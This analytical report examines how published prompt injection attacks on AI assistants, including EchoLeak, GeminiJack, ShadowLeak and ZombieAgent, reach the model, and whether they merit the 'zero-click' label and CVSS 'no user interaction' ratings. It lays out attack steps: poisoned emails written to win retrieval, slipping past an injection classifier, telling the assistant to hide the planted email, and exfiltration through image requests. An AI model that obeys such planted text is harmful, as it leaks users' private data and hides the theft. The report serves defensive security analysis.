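# Zero-click claims and what the victim must do in published prompt injection exploits

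## How planted instructions reach an AI assistant, and where the victim comes in

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into an email, file, web page or customer record that an AI assistant later reads while working for someone else. If the assistant treats them as a legitimate request, it may search the victim's files, change a record or send private data to the attacker, using the victim's access permissions. The attacker needs no account on the assistant. This differs from direct prompt injection, which *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes as the attacker typing the instructions into the system directly.

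Researchers who publish such attacks often label them "zero-click", meaning that the victim need do nothing, but they use the label loosely. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the security firm Zenity presented attacks on six products, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, that an attacker could trigger with "little or no user interaction". That phrase covers both attacks that need some action from the victim and attacks that need none. To tell which kind an attack is, one has to follow the planted text from its arrival until data leaves.

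### Why a model can take content for instructions

A large language model (LLM), the component that produces an assistant's answers, takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it. When someone types a request, a program around the model, called the controller, assembles this sequence. In a typical agent, according to *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026), it contains the user's prompts, the interaction history, the agent's tool calls and their results. When an employee asks for a summary of an email, the controller therefore adds the email's text to her request, and the model receives both together.

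The controller wraps each part in tags for roles such as system, user or tool. Developers train models to rank these roles, so that a model should use a web page fetched by a tool as information and never follow instructions in it. But the tags are a convention inside the text that the model has to learn to follow. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such labels and delimiters are useful engineering practice but create no hard security boundary.

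Some older technologies also mixed data with commands, and solved the problem by separating them. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, which stopped this. Similarly, a developer can pass outside input to a database as a parameter, which the engine never executes as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no such remedy, because the model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. In his example, a candidate hides a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system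 will score, and the system may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

Experiments on models' internal activations support this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on activations from identical stretches of web text that differed only in their role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of a model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the tag for user text. Style therefore affected the classifiers' results more than the tags did. This is a single conversation, though the researchers report the same pattern in other models. It implies that a planted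 email that sounds like a request from the user can acquire some of the user's authority, whatever tag surrounds it.

### What retrieval, tools and connected accounts add

Outsiders can get instructions to an AI assistant through retrieval, tools and connected accounts. They would have few ways to do so if the assistant read only what its user typed.

Retrieval is the step in which an assistant searches a store of documents and gives the best matches to the model. In a common design, software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and copies them into the prompt. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an email attack that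 Ravia's group found on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history. Ravia assumes the embedding design for the sake of argument, since Microsoft has not published the details of its search. On that assumption, an ordinary email occupies one point in the space of possible subjects, and the search retrieves it only for questions near that point.

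The controller offers the model tools, such as functions for opening a web page, searching a drive or sending a message. The model writes a call, the controller runs it and pastes the result back into the text, and the model continues from there. Each result can bring in planted text, even late in a task that began with a harmless request. The possible harm also depends on the tools, and David C puts it at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them.

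An assistant connected to a user's accounts can read strangers' mail and internal files with the same permissions. Only employees can open Copilot, but anyone who can email an employee can put text where Copilot will search. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack that Ravia describes, assumes an attacker who cannot query the assistant but can email someone whose assistant can read everything that person can.

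### A poisoned supplier email in five steps

In an invented example, Marta keeps the accounts at a furniture maker, and her AI assistant can search her mailbox and the firm's shared drive, open web pages and send email. A stranger posing as a supplier emails her about new delivery terms. Mixed in with the ordinary paragraphs are instructions for the assistant to find the firm's bank details and send them to an outside address. For the attack to succeed, five things must happen: the email arrives, the assistant reads it, its model obeys the instructions, the assistant takes an action, and data leaves the firm.

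Marta does not have to do anything for an attacker's email to arrive. Her mailbox accepts mail from strangers, and an email with no malicious attachment has a fair chance of passing the spam filter. Reddy and Gujral assume that it does. A planted document, however, reaches the shared drive only if somebody saves it there or accepts an outsider's offer to share it, and a poisoned web page stays on the attacker's server until a person or an agent visits it.

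Whether the assistant then reads the email depends on how the firm has set it up and on what Marta does. If it sorts every message on arrival, it reads the planted text without any action from her. If it works only when she asks, she might ask which suppliers have changed their terms this month, and retrieval might pick out the stranger's email along with those from real suppliers. She might instead open the email and ask for a summary, which would certainly give the model the planted text, or as much of it as fits in its input. Or she might click a link in the email and open a page that an assistant in her browser reads.

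An assistant that reads a planted instruction may not follow it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting these attacks, treats the presence of an injected instruction and the success of the attack as separate events. Whether the first leads to the second depends on the model and the wording of the planted text, not on anything Marta does. Ye and colleagues gave agents a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets on the same machine. A fake user command in the page got the agent to upload the file in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the rate rose to between 56 and 70%. The agents were assigned the poisoned page, so the figures leave out cases in which an agent would never have come across it.

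Marta may get a say when the agent acts. It has to look up the bank details and then write to the outside address. Firms can let an assistant search freely but require it to ask before it sends anything, in which case Marta would see a request and could accept or refuse it. Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents* describes this human check as the assumption behind enterprise deployments of AI. An assistant with broader standing permissions would skip the request and send the email without Marta seeing it.

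Exfiltration, the step in which the stolen data leaves for the attacker, happens at the same time as the action if the assistant can send mail. Otherwise, the data needs another way out. The assistant might show Marta a link with the data in its address, in which case the attacker gets the data only if she clicks. It might also show an image from an outside server. Her browser fetches images automatically, and the request carries the data away unless the firm or the software maker has blocked such requests.

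### Five kinds of victim involvement

Marta's possible part in all this comes down to five kinds of involvement, which arise at different steps.

| Kind of involvement | What the victim does | Where it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| No one acts | Nothing; the agent starts by itself, for example when an email arrives | Any step |
| Ordinary question | Uses the assistant as usual, without mentioning the attacker's item, and the assistant finds it | Reading |
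| Handling the planted item | Opens, uploads, summarises or assigns the attacker's own item | Arrival, reading |
| Following a link | Clicks the attacker's link, accepts an invitation or visits the attacker's page | Arrival, reading, exfiltration |
| Approval | Accepts a request from the agent to take an action | Action, exfiltration |

Whether the victim asks an ordinary question or handles the planted item directly matters most for the attacker's chance of success. When Marta asks for a summary of the stranger's email, the assistant doesn't need to search for it, but when she asks about suppliers in general, the search has to retrieve it. Her caution also protects her more in some cases than in others. She can decline to click a stranger's link and read an approval request carefully, but she has no reason to avoid asking about her own suppliers.

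One chain can require several of these actions. Marta's question may bring up the email, the assistant may ask her permission to open the finance folder, and the data may leave only once she clicks a link in the answer. Removing one requirement leaves the others in place. Ravia recounts how his group improved the last step of EchoLeak. In an early version the victim had to click a link, in a later one she had to accept an invitation to a site, and in the final one she had to do neither. In all of them she still had to ask Copilot a question, or the planted email would never have reached the model. Reddy and Gujral say the link version was not yet zero-click because the user would have to click. By their account, then, the label describes how the data got out and doesn't cover how the planted text got in.

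### Where "zero-click" comes from

The term "zero-click" comes from attacks on phones. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, contrast a "one-click" attack of 2016, in which the target had to click a link in a text message, with a later exploit from the spyware seller NSO Group that hid in a file sent over Apple's iMessage. The phone processed the file well before showing the message, so the owner didn't have to do anything. Citizen Lab, the research group that caught that exploit, also caught a successor in 2023, which it said worked "without any interaction from the victim" (quoted in Beer, 2025, *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*).

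An assistant that sorts mail on arrival fits this pattern closely. An assistant that waits for a question fits it less well, and writers differ over whether the question counts as user interaction. Ravia claims that EchoLeak needs "no specific user interaction" and that, to his group's knowledge, nothing in the user's behaviour could have prevented it. Adversa AI similarly defines a zero-click victim as one who takes no action outside the normal workflow, which includes asking the assistant a routine question. This view has some merit. Beer and Groß call a zero-click exploit impossible to prevent except by not using the device, and one could say that declining to use an office assistant is the same sort of exception.

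Others count the user's question as something the attack needs. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that the EchoLeak attacker still has to make sure that retrieval picks up the email when a user asks something innocuous. *Reprompt*, a Cloud Security Alliance article on a newer, single-click attack against Copilot, describes the lack of any need for user prompts as a fundamental difference from EchoLeak. By that measure, a one-click attack can require less of its victim, in one respect, than a zero-click one. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak requires no user action beyond Copilot processing the email, but their threat model assumes an employee who will "at least occasionally invoke Copilot", and their diagram of the attack shows her asking for sensitive information.

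The comparison with phones holds for Marta's ability to protect herself, since neither attack involves a suspicious act she could avoid. It holds less well for the attacker's chances of success. NSO's exploit only needed the phone to receive the message, but the supplier email works only if Marta asks her assistant about a subject close enough to the planted text for retrieval to pick it out from everything else in her mailbox. The sender can't control what she asks, though he can improve his odds by guessing at her questions.

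## What "zero-click" and "no user interaction" mean

A blog post about an attack can leave open whether the victim's question counts as an action, but whoever scores the attack has to decide. Security teams rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has a field for user interaction. The software's maker usually fills in the fields when it publishes a flaw under a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. Microsoft set user interaction to None for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

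### The user interaction field

FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, defines two values for the User Interaction field in version 3.1, the version Microsoft used. A flaw gets None if an attacker can exploit it without interaction from any user, and Required if a user has to take some action first. FIRST says the field separates attacks that work "solely at the will of the attacker" from those in which another user, or a process that a user started, has to take part. Its example of Required is a flaw that an attacker may be able to exploit only while a system administrator installs an application. The administrator in this example is doing her job and makes no mistake, but the value would be the same if the attacker had tricked her into installing the application.

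FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the value Required for user interaction with two values. One of them, Passive, covers limited interaction with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload. FIRST considers this interaction involuntary, and the user does not actively subvert any protection. Its examples are using a website altered to display malicious content, running an application that calls a malicious file planted on the machine, and using an application that sends traffic over a compromised network.

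The value Active covers a user's specific, conscious interactions with the system and the payload, or actions that subvert protections. FIRST's examples include importing a file in a specific manner, placing files in a particular directory before running code, and accepting or dismissing security warnings. The value None keeps its old meaning, and FIRST's example is an attacker who sends packets to a target system. Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming*, a guide for security staff, adds a routine login as an example of passive interaction and disabling a security feature as an example of active interaction.

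### Which value fits an ordinary question

When Marta asks her assistant which suppliers have changed their terms, she starts the search that finds the stranger's email. Under version 3.1 this looks like Required, because the email reaches the model only because she asked, and the attack could not work until she did.

FIRST's definition of None makes no exception for routine actions, such as an employee's everyday use of her assistant. One could still argue for None by treating that use as part of the system's configuration, because FIRST tells scorers to assume that the system has any specific configuration an attack needs. But user interaction has its own field, and for that reason FIRST tells scorers to leave it out of Attack Complexity, the field for conditions beyond the attacker's control. None would be right if Copilot also read mail by itself in some common setting, but Ravia describes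 it as retrieving content in response to the user's queries.

Version 4.0 makes the choice easier, because Passive fits well. The closest of FIRST's examples is the planted file, in which someone runs a program for her own purposes and the program calls the attacker's file. Marta likewise uses her assistant for her own purposes, and it reads the attacker's email. She may not even have opened the email, but that doesn't rule out Passive, because the person who runs the program never touches the file either. Version 4.0 split the old Required into Passive and Active, so a scorer who accepts Passive under 4.0 should also choose Required under 3.1.

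Version 4.0 also has a field called Attack Requirements, for conditions that arise naturally from how a system runs. Unless the attacker overcomes them, the attack may succeed only occasionally. FIRST's main example is a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of events, where an attacker may need several attempts against the same target. Retrieval is similar because the attacker does not fully control whether the search picks his email. A scorer could therefore record Marta's question under User Interaction and the search under Attack Requirements. Under version 3.1, the search could only go into Attack Complexity. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a security company's first impressions of version 4.0, says that scorers previously put such conditions there or left them out. For EchoLeak, Microsoft set Attack Complexity to Low, the value for attacks that an attacker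 can expect to repeat successfully.

### EchoLeak's score, worked through

The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces Microsoft's values for EchoLeak. Four of the eight fields describe how hard the attack is. It works over a network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L), and requires no privileges (PR:N) and no user interaction (UI:N). The other four describe the harm. Scope is changed (S:C), meaning that the attack affects resources outside the flawed component's own security boundary. The loss of confidentiality is high (C:H), the loss of integrity is low (I:L), and there is no loss of availability (A:N).

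Each value has a constant, and two sub-scores combine them. For the harm, the constants are 0.56 for high, 0.22 for low and 0 for none:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

For the difficulty, the constants multiply:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last 0.85 is the constant for UI:N. For UI:R it is 0.62, and the rest of the calculation is the same. When scope is changed, the base score is 1.08 times the sum of the two sub-scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

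| Step | UI:N | UI:R |
|---|---|---|
| Constant for user interaction | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 2.835 |
| Impact | 4.717 | 4.717 |
| Sum | 8.604 | 7.553 |
| Sum × 1.08 | 9.293 | 8.157 |
| Base score, rounded up | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Rating | Critical | High |

FIRST's Critical band starts at 9.0, so this one field decides whether EchoLeak counts as a critical flaw. But that boundary is approximate. FIRST's working group assigned values to real vulnerabilities, sorted them into severity groups, and worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula's parameters until the scores matched the groups to within 0.5. A combination that the working group considered High can therefore score up to 9.3.

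The constants are also not probabilities. A flaw that requires something users do every day gets the same 0.62 as one that requires an installation once a year.

Attack Complexity affects the score even more. If a scorer kept UI:N but rated Attack Complexity High because the search is beyond the attacker's control, EchoLeak would score 7.5. With UI:R as well, it would score 6.9, which is Medium. A scorer could justify Low because an attacker can make retrieval more likely by writing an email that covers many subjects, as Ravia's group did. But that work could also justify High, which FIRST reserves for attacks that need measurable effort in preparation.

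The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, scored EchoLeak 7.5. It agreed with Microsoft that the attack needs no user interaction, but its score was lower because it left scope unchanged and recorded no loss of integrity. With UI:R, the NVD's score would drop to 6.5, and the rating would fall from High to Medium. The field therefore changes the rating by one level under either Microsoft's or the NVD's values.

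None of this changed what customers had to do, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and had fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it published the CVE in June. The score therefore affected EchoLeak's reputation more than the timing of any repairs.

### Different values for similar flaws

In March 2026 Microsoft published CVE-2026-26133, another flaw in Copilot. Its one-sentence description is the same as EchoLeak's except for a capital letter. Both describe an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. This time Microsoft rated user interaction as Required, and the score was 7.1 (GCVE, 2026).

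*PT-2026-24950* (2026), an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, describes hidden instructions in files or emails that manipulate Copilot's summaries and may lead users to take harmful actions. Permiso, another security company, describes what appears to be the same attack, in which Copilot reproduces a fake security alert that looks like an official Microsoft message. The victim still has to fall for the alert, whereas EchoLeak sent the data out without any further step from the victim.

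The two values are consistent if Microsoft counts what the user does after the assistant has read the planted text and ignores what the user did to make the assistant read it. None would then mean that the user doesn't have to do anything more once the assistant has read the text, which is narrower than FIRST's definition. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds its own judgement on whether an attacker could automate an attack, and it draws the line in the same place. It answered yes for EchoLeak and no for CVE-2026-26133.

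Other differences are harder to explain from public information. Microsoft used the same sentence to describe two Copilot flaws published two months apart, attributing both to command injection. It rated the first flaw, described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), as Required for user interaction and high for complexity, for a score of 5.3. It rated the second, described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), as None for user interaction and low for complexity, for a score of 7.5. Interaction accounts for the smaller part of the gap, since changing only that value would raise the first score to 5.9, while changing only complexity would raise it to 6.5.

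STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers an earlier flaw, described in almost the same words, that has the same CVSS base values as EchoLeak and the same score of 9.3. The descriptions do not establish what a user had to do in the first case but not in the others, or even whether planted text was involved. Microsoft rates all three Critical on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS.

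The vendor and the NVD score flaws independently, but they also agreed about interaction in a case from outside Microsoft, CVE-2025-54135 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Before version 1.3.9, the agent could create certain settings files without asking the developer, so planted text could get it to write one and then run commands on the developer's machine. Cursor's record in GCVE (2025) lists both scores. GitHub published a score of 8.6, which the NVD lists as 8.5, while the NVD's own score was 9.8. The two differed on complexity, the privileges an attacker needs and scope. Both chose None for interaction, although a developer would normally have to set the agent to work on something that contained the planted text.

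The scorers may have been thinking of the published description's emphasis that the attack works "without user approval". CISA judged that an attacker could not automate it. Unlike Copilot's customers, Cursor's users had to install an update themselves, so a score that overstated how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw would have had some practical effect on them.

### How vendors treat user action in reports

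Companies that run bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws, and must decide whether each report describes a flaw in the product or a user's own choice. Adversa AI recounts several such decisions. In one, Anthropic declined a report about its coding agent because the developer had accepted a prompt to trust the project folder, which Anthropic took as consent to the folder's whole configuration. Adversa AI notes that the tool never shows that prompt when it runs unattended in an automated build.

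Vendors do not always accept reports of attacks that require no user action. At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, a speaker showed an email that took control of Copilot without being opened. Microsoft compared the risk to techniques that attackers use after breaking in, and issued no CVE. Ten months later, it gave a CVE and a score of 9.3 to EchoLeak, which Adversa AI considers structurally similar.

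Cursor at first rejected a different report because the attack came through an outside server connected to the agent, which it considered outside its threat model. It later reopened the case and fixed the flaw. Of the three companies, only Anthropic based its refusal on something the user did, which was to approve a request. Adversa AI sells protection for AI agents and has an interest in making vendors look lax, though it grants that each position is defensible on its own.

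### Three meanings of "zero-click"

Ravia writes that EchoLeak needs no specific user interaction, meaning that the victim does something, but no particular thing. He contrasts this with earlier attacks in which the user explicitly points a chatbot at a malicious resource. His description of retrieval complicates the claim, because an email on a single subject is retrieved only for specific questions. An email that covers more subjects is retrieved for a wider range of questions, so whether the attack is zero-click in his sense depends partly on how well the attacker writes the email.

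Adversa AI instead counts an attack as zero-click if the victim does nothing outside her normal workflow. Marta's request for a summary of the stranger's email is routine, so the attack meets this definition. It doesn't meet Ravia's, because Marta pointed the assistant at the attacker's own item. Adversa AI also observes that no human chose to hand the agent the malicious content in any of the ten attacks on its list. That is a stricter test than its definition, and Marta's summary would fail it.

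Zenity has the strictest definition but applies it loosely. Its *AgentFlayer* page, about attacks on several AI products, defines "0click" as "no user interaction", which is close to FIRST's None. But Zenity writes that the attacks worked without any user action "in several scenarios", which implies that the user had to do something in others. It also says that Google's Gemini misleads users "once engaged", so someone has to engage Gemini first.

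The table applies each definition, as written, to the five kinds of victim involvement.

| Kind of involvement | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Ravia | Adversa AI | Zenity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one acts | None | None | Zero-click | Zero-click | Zero-click |
| Ordinary question | Required | Passive | Zero-click | Zero-click | Not zero-click |
| Handling the planted item | Required | Passive or Active, depending on how deliberate it is | Not zero-click | Zero-click if routine | Not zero-click |
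| Following a link | Required | Passive or Active, depending on how deliberate it is | Not zero-click | Not zero-click | Not zero-click |
| Approval | Required | Active | Not zero-click | Not zero-click | Not zero-click |

A reader who meets the label second-hand cannot tell which column applies. *PT-2025-25212* (2025), Positive Technologies' entry on EchoLeak, describes a "zero-click" flaw that lets an attacker disclose information "without any user interaction". Ravia wrote that the attack needs no specific interaction. Without the word "specific", the claim is stronger and, by his account of how Copilot retrieves email, false.

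### Arguments for and against the label

The main argument for calling such attacks zero-click is that the victim does nothing wrong. Awareness training teaches people to distrust links, attachments and warnings, which helps when an attack depends on a deliberate act. Finite State says user training can mitigate flaws in the Active category. No comparable training exists for asking ordinary questions. Saying the attack "requires user interaction" could lead a manager to think more careful staff would have prevented it, when only the vendor could have. Ravia claims that no setting available to customers would have stopped EchoLeak either.

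Security people already have a category for attacks that wait for blameless behaviour. FIRST classifies an attack through an altered website as Passive because the attacker has to wait for the victim to visit. She has made no mistake by visiting, and training would not help her much, but the field is meant to record whether the attack depends on her, not whether she is to blame.

Defenders of the label can reply that the wait is often short. A planted email may sit in a mailbox for months, and the owner may use her assistant every day. An attacker who writes to everyone in a large firm needs only one of them to ask a suitable question. The need for that question may barely hinder an attacker who will take any data from anyone. It matters more when he wants something from one particular person, who may rarely use the assistant or may ask it about other subjects.

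Ravia says that studying a target and guessing her questions gives a relatively poor retrieval rate, so his group spread its instructions over a long email with sections on many subjects. This is evidence that the exploit depends on the target's questions, since an attacker who could trigger it at will would not need such an email.

The victim's question can also limit what the attacker gets. According to Ravia, EchoLeak could leak whatever was in Copilot's context: the chat history, the documents it had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and her organisation. To get a firm's bank details, an attacker would have needed an employee to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the attacker's email, in a conversation where the bank details were also in context.

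## Attacks that fire when the victim asks an ordinary question

EchoLeak began with one email from a stranger, which did nothing until its recipient asked Microsoft 365 Copilot a question. Several attacks that researchers have since publicised as zero-click also take effect only after the victim asks a question. Some require her to search for a subject the attacker chose, while others work with almost any request about her email.

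### The question EchoLeak waited for

Reddy and Gujral, whose victim uses Copilot at least occasionally, give two examples of what she might ask it for: a summary of her recent emails, or information about a particular project. The summary is more useful to an attacker because it covers whatever has just arrived, so it would probably include the stranger's message regardless of subject. A question about a project would bring up the message only if Copilot's search matched some part of it to that project. Reddy and Gujral treat both requests as normal use and don't say which one the attack needs. Ravia, whose group built the attack, describes the harder case, in which Copilot retrieved the email when someone asked about various topics.

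He adds that the attack worked both with a single question and in the middle of a longer conversation. A longer conversation gives the attacker more to steal. If an employee asked about a salary dispute in the morning and about the leave policy in the same chat that afternoon, the second question could trigger the attack and expose what the employee had said about the dispute.

The email also had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had installed to stop planted instructions from reaching the model, and the group managed to write one that did. The planted text then asked Copilot to leave the email out of its answer, so the victim would not see a stranger's message among the sources. Reddy and Gujral compare what she would have seen to a broken link or image. She would have had no reason to connect her question with a theft or to stop asking questions.

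Ravia's group had a working version of the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made initial repairs in April and completed the fix in May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack, so nobody knows how often real employees' questions would have triggered it.

### Why one email covered many office subjects

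An attacker who relies on a search has to get his text ranked above the victim's own documents. Suppose again that Copilot compares embeddings. The search gives each stored passage *p* a score *s(q, p)* for its closeness to the question *q*, and copies the *k* passages with the highest scores into the prompt. The attacker's passage *a* gets in only if

s(q, a) > s(q, pₖ)

where pₖ is the *k*-th best of the victim's own passages. If the attacker plants *n* passages on different subjects, only the best of them has to pass:

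max[s(q, a₁), …, s(q, aₙ)] > s(q, pₖ)

A paragraph about delivery terms scores well when Marta asks about delivery terms and badly when she asks about parental leave. Adding a paragraph about parental leave raises the left-hand side for the second question without lowering it for the first. The attacker can't do much about the right-hand side, which depends on how much the victim already has on the subject. If the firm keeps a dozen good documents on parental leave, the attacker's paragraph may score lower than all of them.

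To raise the left-hand side, Ravia's group could have sent many short emails, but they chose to send one long one, which the search would cut into separate passages. They presented each section as a complete guide to an office topic, such as taking on new employees, common questions for the personnel department, or leave of absence, and repeated the attacker's instructions in each one. The repetition was necessary because the search returns passages and not whole emails, so a section without the instructions could have reached the prompt and had no effect.

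Employees at almost any company ask about these subjects, so the attacker did not need to study the target or know that Marta's firm makes furniture. But this approach required an email that would look odd to anyone who opened it, since few strangers send a complete guide to another company's leave policy.

The group also considered changing a few random characters in a text, which can leave it understandable to a language model but may change its embedding a lot. They tested this with an OpenAI embedding model and measured cosine similarity, a standard measure of closeness that reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. An attacker could in principle use such changes to spread copies of one message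 across the whole range of subjects. But the attacker would have to know which embedding model the target used, and Microsoft had not published that for Copilot, so the group went back to plain office subjects.

Ravia says that this was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for various topics. He does not say how many questions they tried, what share worked, or how much other material was in the mailbox. A planted email is more likely to be retrieved from a test account with little else in it. Laboratory measurements give a better idea of how often planted text is retrieved.

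### Three ways out, each needing less from the victim

After Copilot read the email, the attack still had to get the stolen data to the attacker. Ravia's group tried several versions of this step, each meant to remove something the victim had to do.

In the first version, Copilot's answer contained a link with the stolen data in its address. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites before the user sees them, but the filter missed some forms of link. The victim had to click the link, and she might well not have done so because it had nothing to do with her question.

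The group then replaced the link with an image, which the browser would fetch without a click. But the page that displays Copilot's answers has a content security policy, which lists the servers from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to load the image.

Microsoft's own services were on the list, so the group looked for one that would pass the request on. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim connected to her SharePoint account and accepted an invitation to a site she had never heard of. Ravia regards this as a full exfiltration chain, though it still relied on an unlikely act. Finally, the group found a Microsoft Teams service that passed the request on without an invitation.

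| Way out | What the victim does to get the email read | What she does to let the data out |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the answer | Asks Copilot a question | Clicks the link |
| Image, passed on by SharePoint | Asks Copilot a question | Accepts an invitation to the attacker's site |
| Image, passed on by Teams | Asks Copilot a question | Nothing |

The middle column never changes, and "zero-click" describes only the last column of the last row.

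The Teams version removed the click, which helped the attacker because any question that brought up the email could also complete the theft, provided the model followed the email's instructions. Removing the click made theft more likely once the model had read the email, but it didn't make the model more likely to read it.

One of the defences Reddy and Gujral suggest is that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user explicitly asks for it. The planted text could then reach the model only if Marta asked for outside mail, which her general question did not do. Reddy and Gujral reasoned about this defence but did not test it. Its drawback is that Marta's suppliers are all outsiders, so an assistant that ignored their emails could not tell her which of them had changed their terms.

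### GeminiJack needed a search on the attacker's subject

In December 2025, the AI security firm Noma described a similar attack on Google products. The flaw, which Noma named GeminiJack, affected Gemini Enterprise (AI assistant tools for companies) and Vertex AI Search (a service for building search systems). Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day.

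In GeminiJack, the attacker planted text in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* relays an example from Levi, a researcher at Noma. An attacker shares a Google Doc containing instructions about budgets, and the account owner gets no notification. When any employee later searches Gemini Enterprise for budgets, it retrieves the document and carries out the instructions. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, gives the search as "show me our budgets".

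The search therefore had to relate to the planted text. An employee who asked Gemini Enterprise about holiday dates would have had no reason to receive a document about budgets. The attacker could make up for this, as Ravia's group did, by choosing a subject that is common to every company and that somebody is sure to ask about. Budgets meet both conditions, but a company is likely to have plenty of its own documents about them, so the planted one would compete with more documents in the search than one on an obscure subject would.

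The stolen data left by the same kind of route as in the final version of EchoLeak. Levi told TechFinitive that Google did not filter the HTML in the assistant's answers, so an image in the answer sent a request to the attacker's server when it loaded. The employee saw her search results and did nothing else.

Journalists described GeminiJack differently. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the attack starts automatically when the target completes a routine search. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says that the attack needed no user interaction, and that sending a crafted document, invitation or email was enough. Noma, quoted by Paganini, said that "No clicks were required". That is accurate, because typing a search does not involve clicking on anything the attacker sent. SecurityWeek's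 version is inaccurate, because a crafted document would have had no effect until someone's search retrieved it. Google had resolved the flaw by November 2025, according to SC Media.

### Requests that cover a whole mailbox

An assistant sometimes goes through the contents of a connected account instead of searching by subject. The planted text then has to fall within the range the user asked for, and its subject may hardly matter.

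The security company Radware found an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the demonstration in four steps: the attacker sends an email, the mailbox contains personal data worth stealing, the user gives the agent a task, and the agent carries out the rest of the attack. Radware's example of the task begins "I want you to do deep research on my emails from today". The user then asks the agent to check every source that could have information about her new employee process.

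This attack requires more than an everyday question. The victim had to have connected her Gmail account to ChatGPT, selected Deep Research and given it access to the web. She also had to ask about her mail from a period that included the day the attacker's message arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* mentions two of these conditions, the Gmail connection and the request for web sources. Radware's summary says that the email leaks data "with no user action", but the third step it lists is waiting for the user to prompt the agent.

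It's less clear whether the task had to relate to the planted text, because Radware describes only one pairing of task and email. The attacker's email was disguised as a message about a restructuring and referred to an employee's personal details, which suited a request about new employees. But the agent was going through all of the day's mail, and Radware reports that it read both the genuine personnel email and the attacker's. A request for research on the day's invoices might also have worked if the agent had opened every message to look for them.

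EchoLeak sent data out through the victim's browser, which had to display Copilot's answer. ShadowLeak did not need this step, because Deep Research opened the attacker's address itself from OpenAI's servers. Nothing appeared on the victim's screen, and the security software on her company's network could not see the request. Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

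Eight days later, Radware reported another attack, which it called ZombieAgent. By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the web addresses it opens, but Radware found a way around the restriction. As before, the attacker sent an email and the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* gives no exact wording for the request. It says any Gmail-related action will trigger the attack, because ChatGPT then reads the inbox and comes across the attacker's email. If that is right, ZombieAgent needs the least specific question of the attacks on email. However, the published evidence doesn't fully support the claim. A request to summarise the inbox would include a recent message from a stranger, but a request to find a flight confirmation from last spring gives ChatGPT no obvious reason to open that message, and Radware doesn't report testing requests like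 this.

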